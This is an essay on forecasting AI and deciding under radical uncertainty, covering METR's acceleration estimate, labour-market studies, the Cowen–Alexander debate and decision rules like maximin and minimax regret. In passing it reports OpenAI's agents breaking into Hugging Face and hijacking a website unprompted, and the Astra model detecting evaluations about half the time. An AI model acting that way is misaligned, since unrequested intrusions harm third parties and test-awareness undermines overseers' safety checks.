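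By the end of 2026, people disagreed about how well earlier forecasts had done. Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data between August and October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to the research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reads this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Naam calculates from the length of real tasks in October 2026 that the original scenario was more than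 a hundred times too optimistic. Zvi and Naam could both be right, because Zvi is comparing the speed of progress at a company and Naam what its agents can finish alone.

Outsiders can't easily settle how much of the speed-up came from AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR also acknowledged that its index measures easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

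Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if this acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year, though she calls that extrapolation "naive". AI that speeds up AI research also changes the conditions behind the trend, so past growth is a weaker guide when people most want one.

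Hayek's premise that nobody can predict more than a pattern is therefore too strong for AI capabilities. Researchers can accurately predict the loss of a planned model. They can also predict how long it will take for the length of checkable tasks AI can complete to double, to within a factor of about two. For less checkable work, they can say little more than that AI will improve. These predictions help the case of people who fear AI as much as that of people who welcome it.

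### Jobs and output

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. He was much more accurate about the technology than about the job. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses a lot of AI, employed 55% more radiologists than when he spoke. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to doctors and patients, decide which scans to take and check what the software has found.

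Economists studying what AI has already done to jobs don't agree either. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared people of the same age in jobs that AI could affect a lot, such as programming and customer service, with those in jobs it could affect less. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs AI could affect most had fallen by 13% relative to the others since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs had no such decline. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap for young workers at 19% but still found no widespread displacement.

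Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily in the pandemic began to cut back, so AI may not be the cause of the gap. The three economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same company in the same month. That removes the effect of anything that hits the whole company equally, but not of a downturn that leads companies to stop hiring junior programmers first. The gap is also relative, so it could widen even if every group were finding more work, as long as young people in exposed jobs gained the least.

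Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. By the end of 2024, many of the workers used chatbots, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two studies needn't contradict each other, since Danish workers of all ages may differ from young Americans, and conditions in 2024 may differ from those in 2026. But a reader of only one study would make a very different forecast from a reader of only the other, and neither could say what will happen when AI agents can do a week's work.

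In research that MIT's business school described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A forecaster who predicted coding activity perfectly but assumed that releases would grow in proportion would have predicted up to six times the actual growth in releases.

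A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that coding makes up a share $s$ of the work behind a release, and that the rest consists of deciding what to build, testing it and persuading colleagues to approve it. If AI makes the coding $r$ times as fast and leaves everything else alone, the number of releases is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/r}$$

With $r = 2.8$ (a rise of 180%), releases go up by 30% if $s$ is about 36%. At that value of $s$, releases would rise by only about 56% even if coding took no time. The real explanation may be different, since programmers with AI may write more code for each release, some of it useless. But anyone forecasting the result would need to know $s$, which companies change when they reorganise their work.

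Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution explains why the missing numbers are hard to get. He recalls the economist Ludwig Lachmann telling him that capital is a structure of things that complement one another, so the value of a machine depends on what surrounds it. Likewise, a coding agent may be very useful to a company with good automatic tests and almost useless to one where every change needs four signatures. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's tests won't by itself persuade companies to hand work over. Knowledge of these conditions is spread among millions of managers, like the knowledge of half-empty steamers in Hayek's example, and many of the managers haven't decided yet what they will do.

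Hayek's premise holds up well for AI's social consequences, at least with present methods. Economists can say that demand for some beginners' work will probably weaken and that gains will be larger where little stands between the task and the finished product, but not how many jobs will disappear or whether new ones will replace them.

Suppose the best capability forecast is exactly right, and by 2028 AI can do a month of a software engineer's work without help. A hospital could use it to repair its old computer systems cheaply. Criminals could use it to search the same systems for weaknesses, and AI agents might do so without being asked, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Knowing the date would help the hospital and the police prepare, but no one could tell from it which use would matter more.

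## Does radical uncertainty justify going ahead?

People who accept that nobody can forecast AI's effects on society still have to decide whether to go ahead with it. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument for going ahead in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He considers the future of AI radically uncertain, meaning that nobody knows the probabilities and perhaps nobody can even list the possible outcomes.

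The argument in Cowen (2023) has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and nobody can foresee what AI will lead to beyond the short term.
2. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, including human extinction.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than adaptation, so people who think about AI for a long time become too pessimistic.
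4. The stability that Americans are used to is ending anyway, so standing still isn't an option.
5. If the United States waits, China may get there first.
6. Therefore "we should take the plunge".

He doesn't oppose safety work. He supports research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked Cowen's essay in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, as he defines it, is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Zvi Mowshowitz answered Cowen almost line by line. According to Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), by 30 March the economics writer Noah Smith had broadly agreed with Cowen, and Cowen had replied to Alexander.

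### What nobody foresaw

Cowen is surely right that nobody in Gutenberg's time could have foreseen Mao's Red Book. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg recalls a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about life in 2000 that pictured a housewife hosing down her waterproof living room. Weinberg thinks the futurists of that time did quite well at predicting gadgets, including video calls, but badly at predicting society, because they assumed the housewife would still do the cleaning. A commenter thought he overrated even the gadget predictions, because the article also had her melting plastic dishes and washing them down the drain.

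Mowshowitz thinks broad predictions were possible. He considers the Greek myth of Prometheus, in which the gods keep fire from humans because it would let humans displace them, a fair forecast of what happened. But the Greeks told the story long after people had mastered fire, so it's closer to hindsight. He is more convincing when he says that people early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that countries with industry would dominate those without it.

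Cowen knows only in hindsight that fire and the printing press turned out well. His examples show that some unforeseeable changes have been good, and he could fairly add that most big inventions have been. That record is a reason for optimism, but our inability to foresee the effects of inventions adds nothing to it.

### The alien starship

Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen. The aliens might be missionaries or scientists, they might want to buy uranium, or they might have died long ago. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, with the aliens killing everybody in only one of them, and conclude that the risk is 1%. Adding another hundred harmless possibilities would lower the estimate to 0.5%. Alexander objects that the possibilities aren't equally likely or equally specific, so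 counting them is no guide to the risk.

A pessimist could do the same in reverse, by splitting "the aliens kill everybody" into a hundred entries, one for each weapon. The total risk is

$$P(\text{disaster}) = \sum_{i \in D} p_i$$

where $D$ is the set of non-overlapping scenarios that end in disaster and $p_i$ is the probability of each. Every $p_i$ can be tiny while the sum is large. A woman of 95 is unlikely to die of any particular illness in any particular month, but she will very probably die within twenty years. Cowen's second step therefore fails. "AI kills everyone" covers a great many specific scenarios, and their being individually unlikely doesn't make the whole group unlikely.

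Mowshowitz expects that once machines are more capable than people and act on goals of their own, most futures end badly for people, whatever the details. This is a conditional pattern prediction, and it could be right. He also argues that someone who was truly agnostic about the future should notice that most ways of arranging matter contain nothing we value. But the same reasoning would have led people to expect, wrongly, that the printing press would get rid of libraries, since most ways of arranging matter don't contain libraries either.

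Cowen has a good point about long arguments. He makes fun of a "nine-part argument" for doom built on concepts first discussed eleven years earlier on the online forum LessWrong. If an argument has nine steps and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are true is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. If each step has a 50% chance, the total is about 0.2%. People who find every step plausible may be surprised at how low the total is. But 13% is still a frightening chance of extinction, and it may also happen in other ways.

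Alexander also wanted a number from Cowen. He estimates a 33% chance that AI causes extinction, and complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean that, or 1%, or anything in between. He says someone completely uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule also breaks down when the future is split into more than two outcomes, because "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI leaves people alive but powerless" can't each have a probability of 50%.

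One can refuse to give a number without committing the fallacy. In September 2026, after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon publicly warned of human extinction, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* ridiculed employees of AI companies who describe themselves as "under 10%" or "50+" people. The article argues that they have no basis for such figures and know little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe. Yet it doesn't conclude that all is well, and it takes seriously the warning that AI systems often do things their makers didn't intend.

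### Which past cases count?

Cowen might cite a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, so we should need strong evidence before expecting the next one to do it. Alexander replies that about a dozen times, one intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. The first set of cases suggests that the risk is about 0%, and the second that it is about 100%. LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

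Alexander's set is the weaker of the two. *Homo habilis* didn't design *Homo erectus*, and nobody knows whether each successor killed off the species before it. Most people outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA, which doesn't fit a simple story of replacement. But Cowen's set has a gap too, since none of the hundred inventions could make plans.

A better way to choose is to ask which features of the past cases made them safe or dangerous. In 2023 the blogger behind Further or Alternatively divided things into those that are dangerous even when people leave them alone, such as smallpox and hippos, and those that are dangerous only when people use them badly, such as knives and grand pianos. He put AI in the second group because computers had become enormously better at chess, drawing and conversation without ever showing a will of their own. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to talk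 strangely, the company simply stopped it. He suggested that if cleverness alone could produce dangerous desires, we should have seen some resistance by now.

This was a fair question in March 2023, but the evidence has changed. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, hijacked a public website. These incidents don't show that AI will kill anyone, and the agents may have had nothing like desires. But an agent that breaks into a company without being asked to is not a tool in the way a knife is, so the record of earlier tools is a weaker guide to AI agents than it was to the chatbots Cowen was writing about.

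The blogger lists fire among the things that are dangerous on their own. Cowen can say that people learned to live with fire, even though it spreads by itself, and were much better off for it. But they learned from fires that destroyed many houses, and they could do so because no single fire destroyed them all.

### Why disaster is easy to imagine

Cowen points out that "Boom!" is enough to describe a catastrophe, while it's very hard to explain how millions of people will adjust to something new. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from a blank slate, and that at some point their "inner Hayekian" should step in.

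This argument has some merit. When a tin mine fails, an observer can easily list the factories that will run short, but not the substitutes that thousands of users will find, because the users haven't found them yet. Forecasts of harm therefore tend to leave out adaptation. Predictions that AI will put everyone out of work may well leave it out too, as Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists did.

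But Cowen's reason for the bias is that "it is easier to destroy than create". If that is true, disaster is easier to cause as well as to describe, so we should expect more of it than if creating and destroying were equally easy. A house takes months to build and one match to burn down, and an insurer should not cut the premium because fires are easy to imagine. Adaptation also takes time and requires survivors, so it is a good reason not to despair over tin shortages or lost jobs, but a poor reason not to fear an engineered virus.

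### No standing still

Cowen imagines a critic asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that there is no "ongoing stasis" to return to. For their whole lives, most Americans have lived in a country that dominated much of the world, and have seen no truly radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, and thinks American dominance might end too, depending on what happens in Ukraine and Taiwan. If upheaval is coming anyway, he asks, "do we at least get something for our trouble?"

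Cowen says that every available choice is uncertain, so we can't hold uncertainty against only one of them. This step doesn't commit the safe uncertainty fallacy, because he isn't inferring that things will be fine. Alexander doesn't answer this argument. His quotations skip from the remarks about distant possibilities to the call to take the plunge, leaving out Cowen's remarks about the plane, the end of stability and China.

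Cowen's step from radical uncertainty to going ahead depends on why stability is ending. He allows that biomedicine might also bring radical change, but his main reason is AI itself. If people could stop AI, some of the old stability would return, and stopping would look less risky. So he also needs the claim that AI is coming whatever we do. When The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted the essay, its editor took his whole argument to be that the technology "cannot and will not be stopped".

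That claim is easier to defend now than in 2023. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people would keep using existing ones, businesses would keep finding new uses for them, and those models alone could still transform science and the economy. Advocates of a halt therefore can't present it as the safe choice that needs no defence.

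But Rodriguez's point also answers Cowen's question about getting something for our trouble. If today's models could transform medicine, we would get a lot for our trouble even if development of new ones slowed down. Even though we can't stand still, we have to decide how fast to move. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the plane when he says that if everybody had to fly eventually, he would get to work on airplane safety.

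AI development can be slowed without being halted. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), which Carlsmith wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Restraint can be as modest as what OpenAI did in 2026, when it found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. OpenAI still released Astra, although, according to Rodriguez, outside testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, partly because the model detected about half the time that it was being tested.

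So Cowen's fourth step is a good reply to anyone who treats a halt as a return to normal life, but it gives no reason to plunge quickly rather than slowly, or this year rather than after more testing.

### Getting there first

Cowen favors speed mainly because of China. He asks why Americans should wait and get "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem", and he dismisses international cooperation, arguing that governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization.

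Events so far partly support him. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called on AI companies to slow down and proposed outside safety reviewers, shared standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Homeland Security News Wire reports that President Trump refused for fear of losing ground to China. China also rejected the idea. Scientists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, but they weren't competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

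Competition can also make moving fast more dangerous. Boeing hid the limitations of the 737 Max in its hurry to catch up with Airbus, and people died. Since 2025, OpenAI has said in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Every company can reason about its rivals as Cowen does, and they may all end up moving faster than any of them would have chosen.

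Whether America should hurry depends on several probabilities. Suppose that the chance of human extinction is $r_f$ if America develops very capable AI quickly, $r_s$ if it does so slowly, and $r_c$ if China does it first. Suppose also that America is sure to be first if it hurries, and that if it slows down China overtakes it with probability $c$. Slowing down is then safer when

$$(1 - c)\,r_s + c\,r_c < r_f$$

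Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse the numbers, imagines a 50% risk if America builds it quickly and 75% if China does. If building it slowly in America would lower the risk to 40%, slowing down is safer as long as $c$ is below about 29%. If it would lower the risk only to 48%, $c$ has to be below about 7%. This leaves out what sort of government the survivors would have, which matters a lot to Cowen and could justify accepting more risk. But the inequality gives no answer without rough values for all four quantities, and Cowen says nobody can foresee such things. The possibility that China gets there first is a reason to worry about slowing down, but a radical agnostic can't say whether it is reason enough.

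### Cowen's own forecast

Cowen writes that no one can predict the effects of radical technologies even in the medium term: "Not you, not Eliezer, not Sam Altman, and not your next door neighbor". (Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone.) But near the beginning of the same essay, he writes that in his view "the good will considerably outweigh the bad". This compares two large, unknown totals, so the symmetry argument applies to it. Weinberg notices a smaller case of the same problem in Cowen's statement that AI is "very likely to overturn most of our apple carts", which he calls "itself a bold prediction".

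Cowen could reply that "in my view" signals an opinion rather than a claim to knowledge, and that the symmetry argument allows opinions. But then Alexander's 33% is also an opinion, and Cowen can't dismiss it as an "illusion of predictability" while keeping his own.

He could also say that his optimism is a pattern prediction based on history. Big technologies have usually brought more good than harm, at least over the long run, and he isn't forecasting what AI in particular will do. This is probably closest to what he believes. His 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* argues that since we can't trace the distant consequences of most actions, we should generally choose what raises economic growth, provided that it respects human rights and the growth can last. His optimism would then be justified only to the extent that AI resembles earlier technologies, and he and Alexander disagree about how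 close that resemblance is. Growth also can't last if nobody is left, so his own principle gives him reason to care a great deal about extinction even if it is unlikely.

His best fallback is to argue that, if upheaval is coming with or without American AI, it would be better to have American AI. This claim is much weaker than saying that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, and someone who expected terrible things from AI could accept it. But it is still a forecast, and it supports having AI rather than none without settling how fast to develop it.

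### Betting on disaster

In 2026 Cowen took a different line and challenged people who fear AI to bet on it. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, summarises Cowen's post *Mistakes in financial economics* as saying that doomers should be buying puts, which pay out if share prices fall. Cowen reasons, according to Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, that if a catastrophe is likely, signs of it should affect markets before it happens, so people who see it coming could make money and earn credibility. This is consistent with his agnosticism, because he makes no forecast himself and only asks those who do to risk something on theirs.

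Checking whether people invest according to their predictions works well for forecasts of a stock market crash, but less well for AI, because people who worry about extinction often expect enormous profits first. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that they have mostly advised him to buy, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. The worriers and the great optimists agree that AI will be transformative, so they make much the same trades.

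A simple valuation formula shows why share prices may not fall. If companies pay out all their profits, a share is worth roughly

$$\frac{1}{r + q - g}$$

times its yearly profit, where $r$ is the return investors want, $g$ is how fast profits grow and $q$ is the chance each year that everything ends. With $r$ at 8%, $g$ at 3% and no risk of extinction, the share is worth 20 times its profit. If AI raises growth to 8% but brings a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it is still worth 20 times its profit, although humanity now has about a 40% chance of not lasting the decade. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, says that his own gloomy assumptions also give about 20, which is near the actual figure for large American companies. He admits that Cowen has a point about interest rates. People who expect to be either very rich or dead have little reason to save, so if many of them believed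 it, lenders should be charging more.

An investor who correctly bets on an AI catastrophe may be unable to collect, because the seller of the put option may be dead. Bets on smaller disasters can still pay out, and investors do seem to have priced in some of them. Shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike more than doubled in six months of 2026, partly on fears of hacking with AI. Insurers have been more wary, declining to cover AI risks because they don't know the odds. That year the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for the American industry, issued a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many claims, and several large insurers asked regulators to let them exclude such risks.

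## What should one do when the probabilities are unknown?

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for a chance that people can measure and "uncertainty" for one that they can't, and these terms are now standard. Insurers can price the risk of fire, but they can't price the uncertainty around AI. Knight drew the distinction to explain why businesses make profits. If owners could measure every danger in their trade, they could plan for it like any other cost, and competition would push prices down until no profit was left. Profit therefore goes to people who act where nobody can work out the odds, such as a founder who bets on AI. But Knight was explaining who is rewarded for facing uncertainty, not whether everybody else should face it too.

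In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is, while under ignorance they can't complete the list. Cowen thinks we are ignorant about AI as well as uncertain, and he may be right. The rules that follow all need a list of outcomes, so anyone who uses them is claiming to know more about AI than Cowen thinks we do.

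Some people deny that uncertainty in Knight's sense exists. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that we can always assign probabilities, and that all the rules for doing without them are terrible. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and mysterious noises, but it wouldn't follow that the dogs know the odds. He also borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would think of acting on it.

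### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can let AI developers go as fast as they like, let them proceed under conditions such as testing before release, or halt work on more capable models. AI may turn out well, do repairable damage, or cause a catastrophe. The payoffs measure how much better or worse off people would be than today.

| Choice | Good future | Repairable future | Catastrophic future | Average | Largest regret |
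|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 20 | −500 | −127 | 500 |
| Proceed under conditions | 80 | 40 | −60 | 20 | 60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Conditions delay some of the benefits, so they cost 20 in the good future, but they limit the damage in the other two.

Decision theorists agree that, before applying any decision rule, one should eliminate "dominated" options, those that are never better than some other option and sometimes worse. None of the three options here is dominated, because acceleration does best in the good future, conditions in the repairable one and a halt in the catastrophic one. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) say in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that there is no uniquely best way to choose among undominated options, only reasonable ways.

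Write $w(c,s)$ for the payoff of choice $c$ in future $s$, and $n$ for the number of futures.

**Equal probabilities.** Someone with no reason to think one future likelier than another might treat them all as equally likely and choose the highest average:

$$\max_c \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_s w(c,s)$$

The government would proceed under conditions, with an average of 20. But the result depends on how people divide the future into possibilities, as it did with Alexander's starship. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) compares an option that yields 8 or 2 with one that yields 1 or 7, depending on which of two things happens. The first option has the higher average, 5 against 4. If we split the second possibility into two duplicates, the averages become 4 and 5, so the second option has the higher average although nothing in the world has changed. In the AI example, an optimist who split the good future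 into 24 kinds of prosperity would have to accelerate, and a pessimist who split the catastrophe into three would have to halt.

**Maximin.** The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule of looking only at the worst that each choice can bring, and picking the choice whose worst case is least bad:

$$\max_c \; \min_s \; w(c,s)$$

The worst cases are −500, −60 and 0, so the government would halt. It would still halt if conditions could lose only 1 and might gain a million, because maximin considers only each option's worst case. In a similar example from Sunstein, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with unknown odds. A regulator using maximin would have to ban it.

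**Hurwicz's optimism weight.** The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between the best case and the worst, using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 (pure pessimism) and 1 (pure optimism):

$$\max_c \; \Big[\alpha \max_s w(c,s) + (1-\alpha)\min_s w(c,s)\Big]$$

Acceleration scores $600\alpha - 500$, proceeding under conditions scores $140\alpha - 60$, and a halt scores 0. The government should halt if $\alpha$ is below about 0.43, accelerate only if it is above about 0.96, and proceed under conditions in between. The weight $\alpha$ isn't a probability, so evidence about AI can't show that someone has chosen the wrong one. *Decision Criteria*, a teaching page, suggests a high weight where opportunities are plentiful and a low one where threats are, but the disagreement is over whether AI is mainly an opportunity or a threat.

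**Minimax regret.** In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage complained that Wald's rule was too pessimistic. He proposed asking how much worse each choice does than the best available choice in the same future. That gap is the regret, and one should keep the largest possible regret as small as one can:

$$\min_c \; \max_s \; \Big[\max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big]$$

Halting leads to a regret of 100 if the future is good, and accelerating leads to a regret of 500 if there is a catastrophe. The largest regret from imposing conditions is 60, so under the minimax regret rule the government should impose them. People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the two agree only in special cases.

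Adding an option can change how the regret rule ranks the others, a defect that Gray includes in a comparison of eight rules in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*. Suppose someone proposes a huge programme of shelters that would be worth 50 in the catastrophic future and lose 200 in the other two. Its largest regret is 300, so nobody using the rule would build the shelters. But they raise the best available result in the catastrophe from 0 to 50, which makes the largest regret from conditions 110, while the largest from halting is still 100. Under the rule, the government should now halt, even though it would not build the shelters.

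**The worst case over a set of probabilities.** The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 for people who know something about the odds but not enough to settle on one set of numbers. Such a person keeps a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of probabilities that seem possible, works out the lowest average payoff that each choice could have under any of them, and picks the highest of these:

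$$\max_c \; \min_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_s \pi(s)\,w(c,s)$$

This is ordinary averaging if the set contains only one probability distribution, and maximin if it contains all of them. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) describes how to choose a set in between by starting with a best guess and including every distribution within a certain distance of it. A greater distance represents deeper uncertainty.

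The rule fits the way many people behave. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense if they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think more than 30 are black. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case can make both, because the bets on red and on "black or yellow" have known odds.

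Suppose the government thinks that the good and repairable futures are equally likely if there is no catastrophe, and that the probability $q$ of a catastrophe is between zero and 20%. The average payoff is $60 - 560q$ for acceleration and $60 - 120q$ for conditions. At the worst value, 20%, these are −52 and 36, so the government should proceed under conditions. If $q$ might be over 50%, it should halt. The rule favors acceleration only if the government thinks both that the good future is more likely than the repairable one and that the highest plausible $q$ is much lower. If the good future is four times as likely as the repairable one, acceleration is the better choice as long as $q$ can't be higher than about 2.7%. An accelerationist who is sure of that has a good argument, but it depends on knowing that the catastrophe is unlikely.

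Computer scientists have programmed AI agents to choose in this way. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent chooses repeatedly between two options, like slot machines, while an opponent controls their chances of paying out. In the worst environment the rules allow, option 1 pays out 30% of the time and option 2 pays out 40%. The agent sticks to option 2, and would do so even if option 1 kept paying better. That is sensible when an opponent can change the odds at any moment, but where the odds don't work that way, an agent that ignores good results misses out on payouts. In the paper's second experiment, with ordinary random payouts, the agent does learn from its results.

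### Changing one assumption at a time

In the example, halting left people no worse off than today in every future, which is too favorable to halting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could be lost by wrongly rejecting or wrongly signing a proposed treaty to stop work that leads towards superintelligence. Refusing to sign when the danger is real could mean extinction. Signing when it isn't would mean giving up economic, medical and military benefits, and a country that signs might also fall behind others that don't. *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the writer Anthony DiGiovanni's concern that research may pile up unreleased during a pause and then come out all at once, leaving less time to handle it carefully.

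Suppose, then, that halting brings a loss of 80 in every future. (The 80 excludes missed cures, which the table already counts as gains that a halt gives up.) The worst cases are now −500, −60 and −80, so someone using maximin would proceed under conditions. Conditions now beat a halt in all three futures, so no rule is needed to reject the halt. Under maximin, the choice switches from halting to proceeding under conditions when the loss from halting exceeds 60. The choice under even the most cautious rule therefore depends on what happens to countries that stop, and nobody can find that out by reflecting on how ignorant we are.

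The table also assumed that conditions work. If the catastrophe is no worse without them, the payoffs for acceleration might be 100, 40 and −60. Acceleration is then never worse than conditions, and it is better by 20 in the good future. Someone using maximin would still halt, but someone using equal probabilities or regret would accelerate.

Conditions could also fail in a worse way, by doing nothing to reduce the harm of a catastrophe. Suppose the loss is 500 with or without them, so that their payoffs are 80, 20 and −500. Acceleration again dominates conditions, but halting now has the best average payoff (0, against −127 for acceleration) and the smallest maximum regret (100 against 500). Accelerationists who argue that safety rules are useless are therefore making a case for halting, unless they add that the catastrophe would be mild or is very unlikely.

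Much of the dispute is therefore about whether safeguards work, which is a question of fact. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) outlines what serious safeguards would involve. Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels by how dangerous they might be, and under a precautionary approach it would move a model to a stricter level while the estimated risk was still fairly low. It would also have to show through extensive testing that a high-level model was safe before releasing it or scaling it up, and then release it in stages. People can check whether such measures catch problems. The early evidence is mixed at best, and outside tests of OpenAI's Astra, for example, were inconclusive.

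A better argument for conditions concerns cost. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the costs of acting early often add up linearly, while harm in a complex system can grow faster. A disease outbreak that doubles every three days is about ten times as large after ten days, and each further delay multiplies it again. If AI harms spread like that, modest early rules could be worth their cost even to a regulator who dislikes precaution. This will vary by harm, since fraud using cloned voices might spread that way but bad transcriptions surely won't.

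The list of futures matters as much as the payoffs. If the catastrophe is left out, acceleration and conditions both average 60, their largest regrets are equal, and halting is dominated. Dominitz and Manski show that the choice can change a great deal with the set of futures, even if the rule and the payoffs stay the same. They use "incredible certitude" for leaving out futures without good evidence, and "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information and keeps far too many in. They want a realistic list, though they admit that this only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic". Their distinction is still useful for describing the dispute over AI. Andreessen's forecast that AI will be good for everyone amounts to a very short list. Someone who wants to stop AI because of any disaster that anyone can imagine is using a very long one, and the same reasoning would also justify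 stopping chemistry.

### Precaution and ruin

The precautionary principle is governments' version of worst-case thinking. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a mild form, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms require anyone who wants to do something new to prove that it is safe.

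Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected the strong forms of the precautionary principle because they lead "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who bans a drug until its makers prove it safe puts at risk the patients it would have cured, and nobody has proved the ban safe either. Such a principle would forbid both developing AI and stopping its development.

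The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, with Read and colleagues (2014), argues in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the principle should be used much less often. They reserve it for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction, and leave everything else to ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Crossing the road can kill you, but your death doesn't cause everyone else to step in front of a car, and if anything makes them more careful. They also exclude small-scale nuclear power, since an accident does local damage of a well-studied kind. They think the principle does apply to genetically modified crops, because the plants can crossbreed with wild ones and nearly everyone eats them.

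This deals with much of Sunstein's objection. If a cure arrives ten years late, many people die, but humanity survives. A government that worries only about ruin can therefore restrict a few dangerous activities without having to forbid their opposites.

Their next argument concerns repetition. If an activity has a probability $p$ of causing ruin each time, the chance that ruin has happened after $n$ rounds is

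$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

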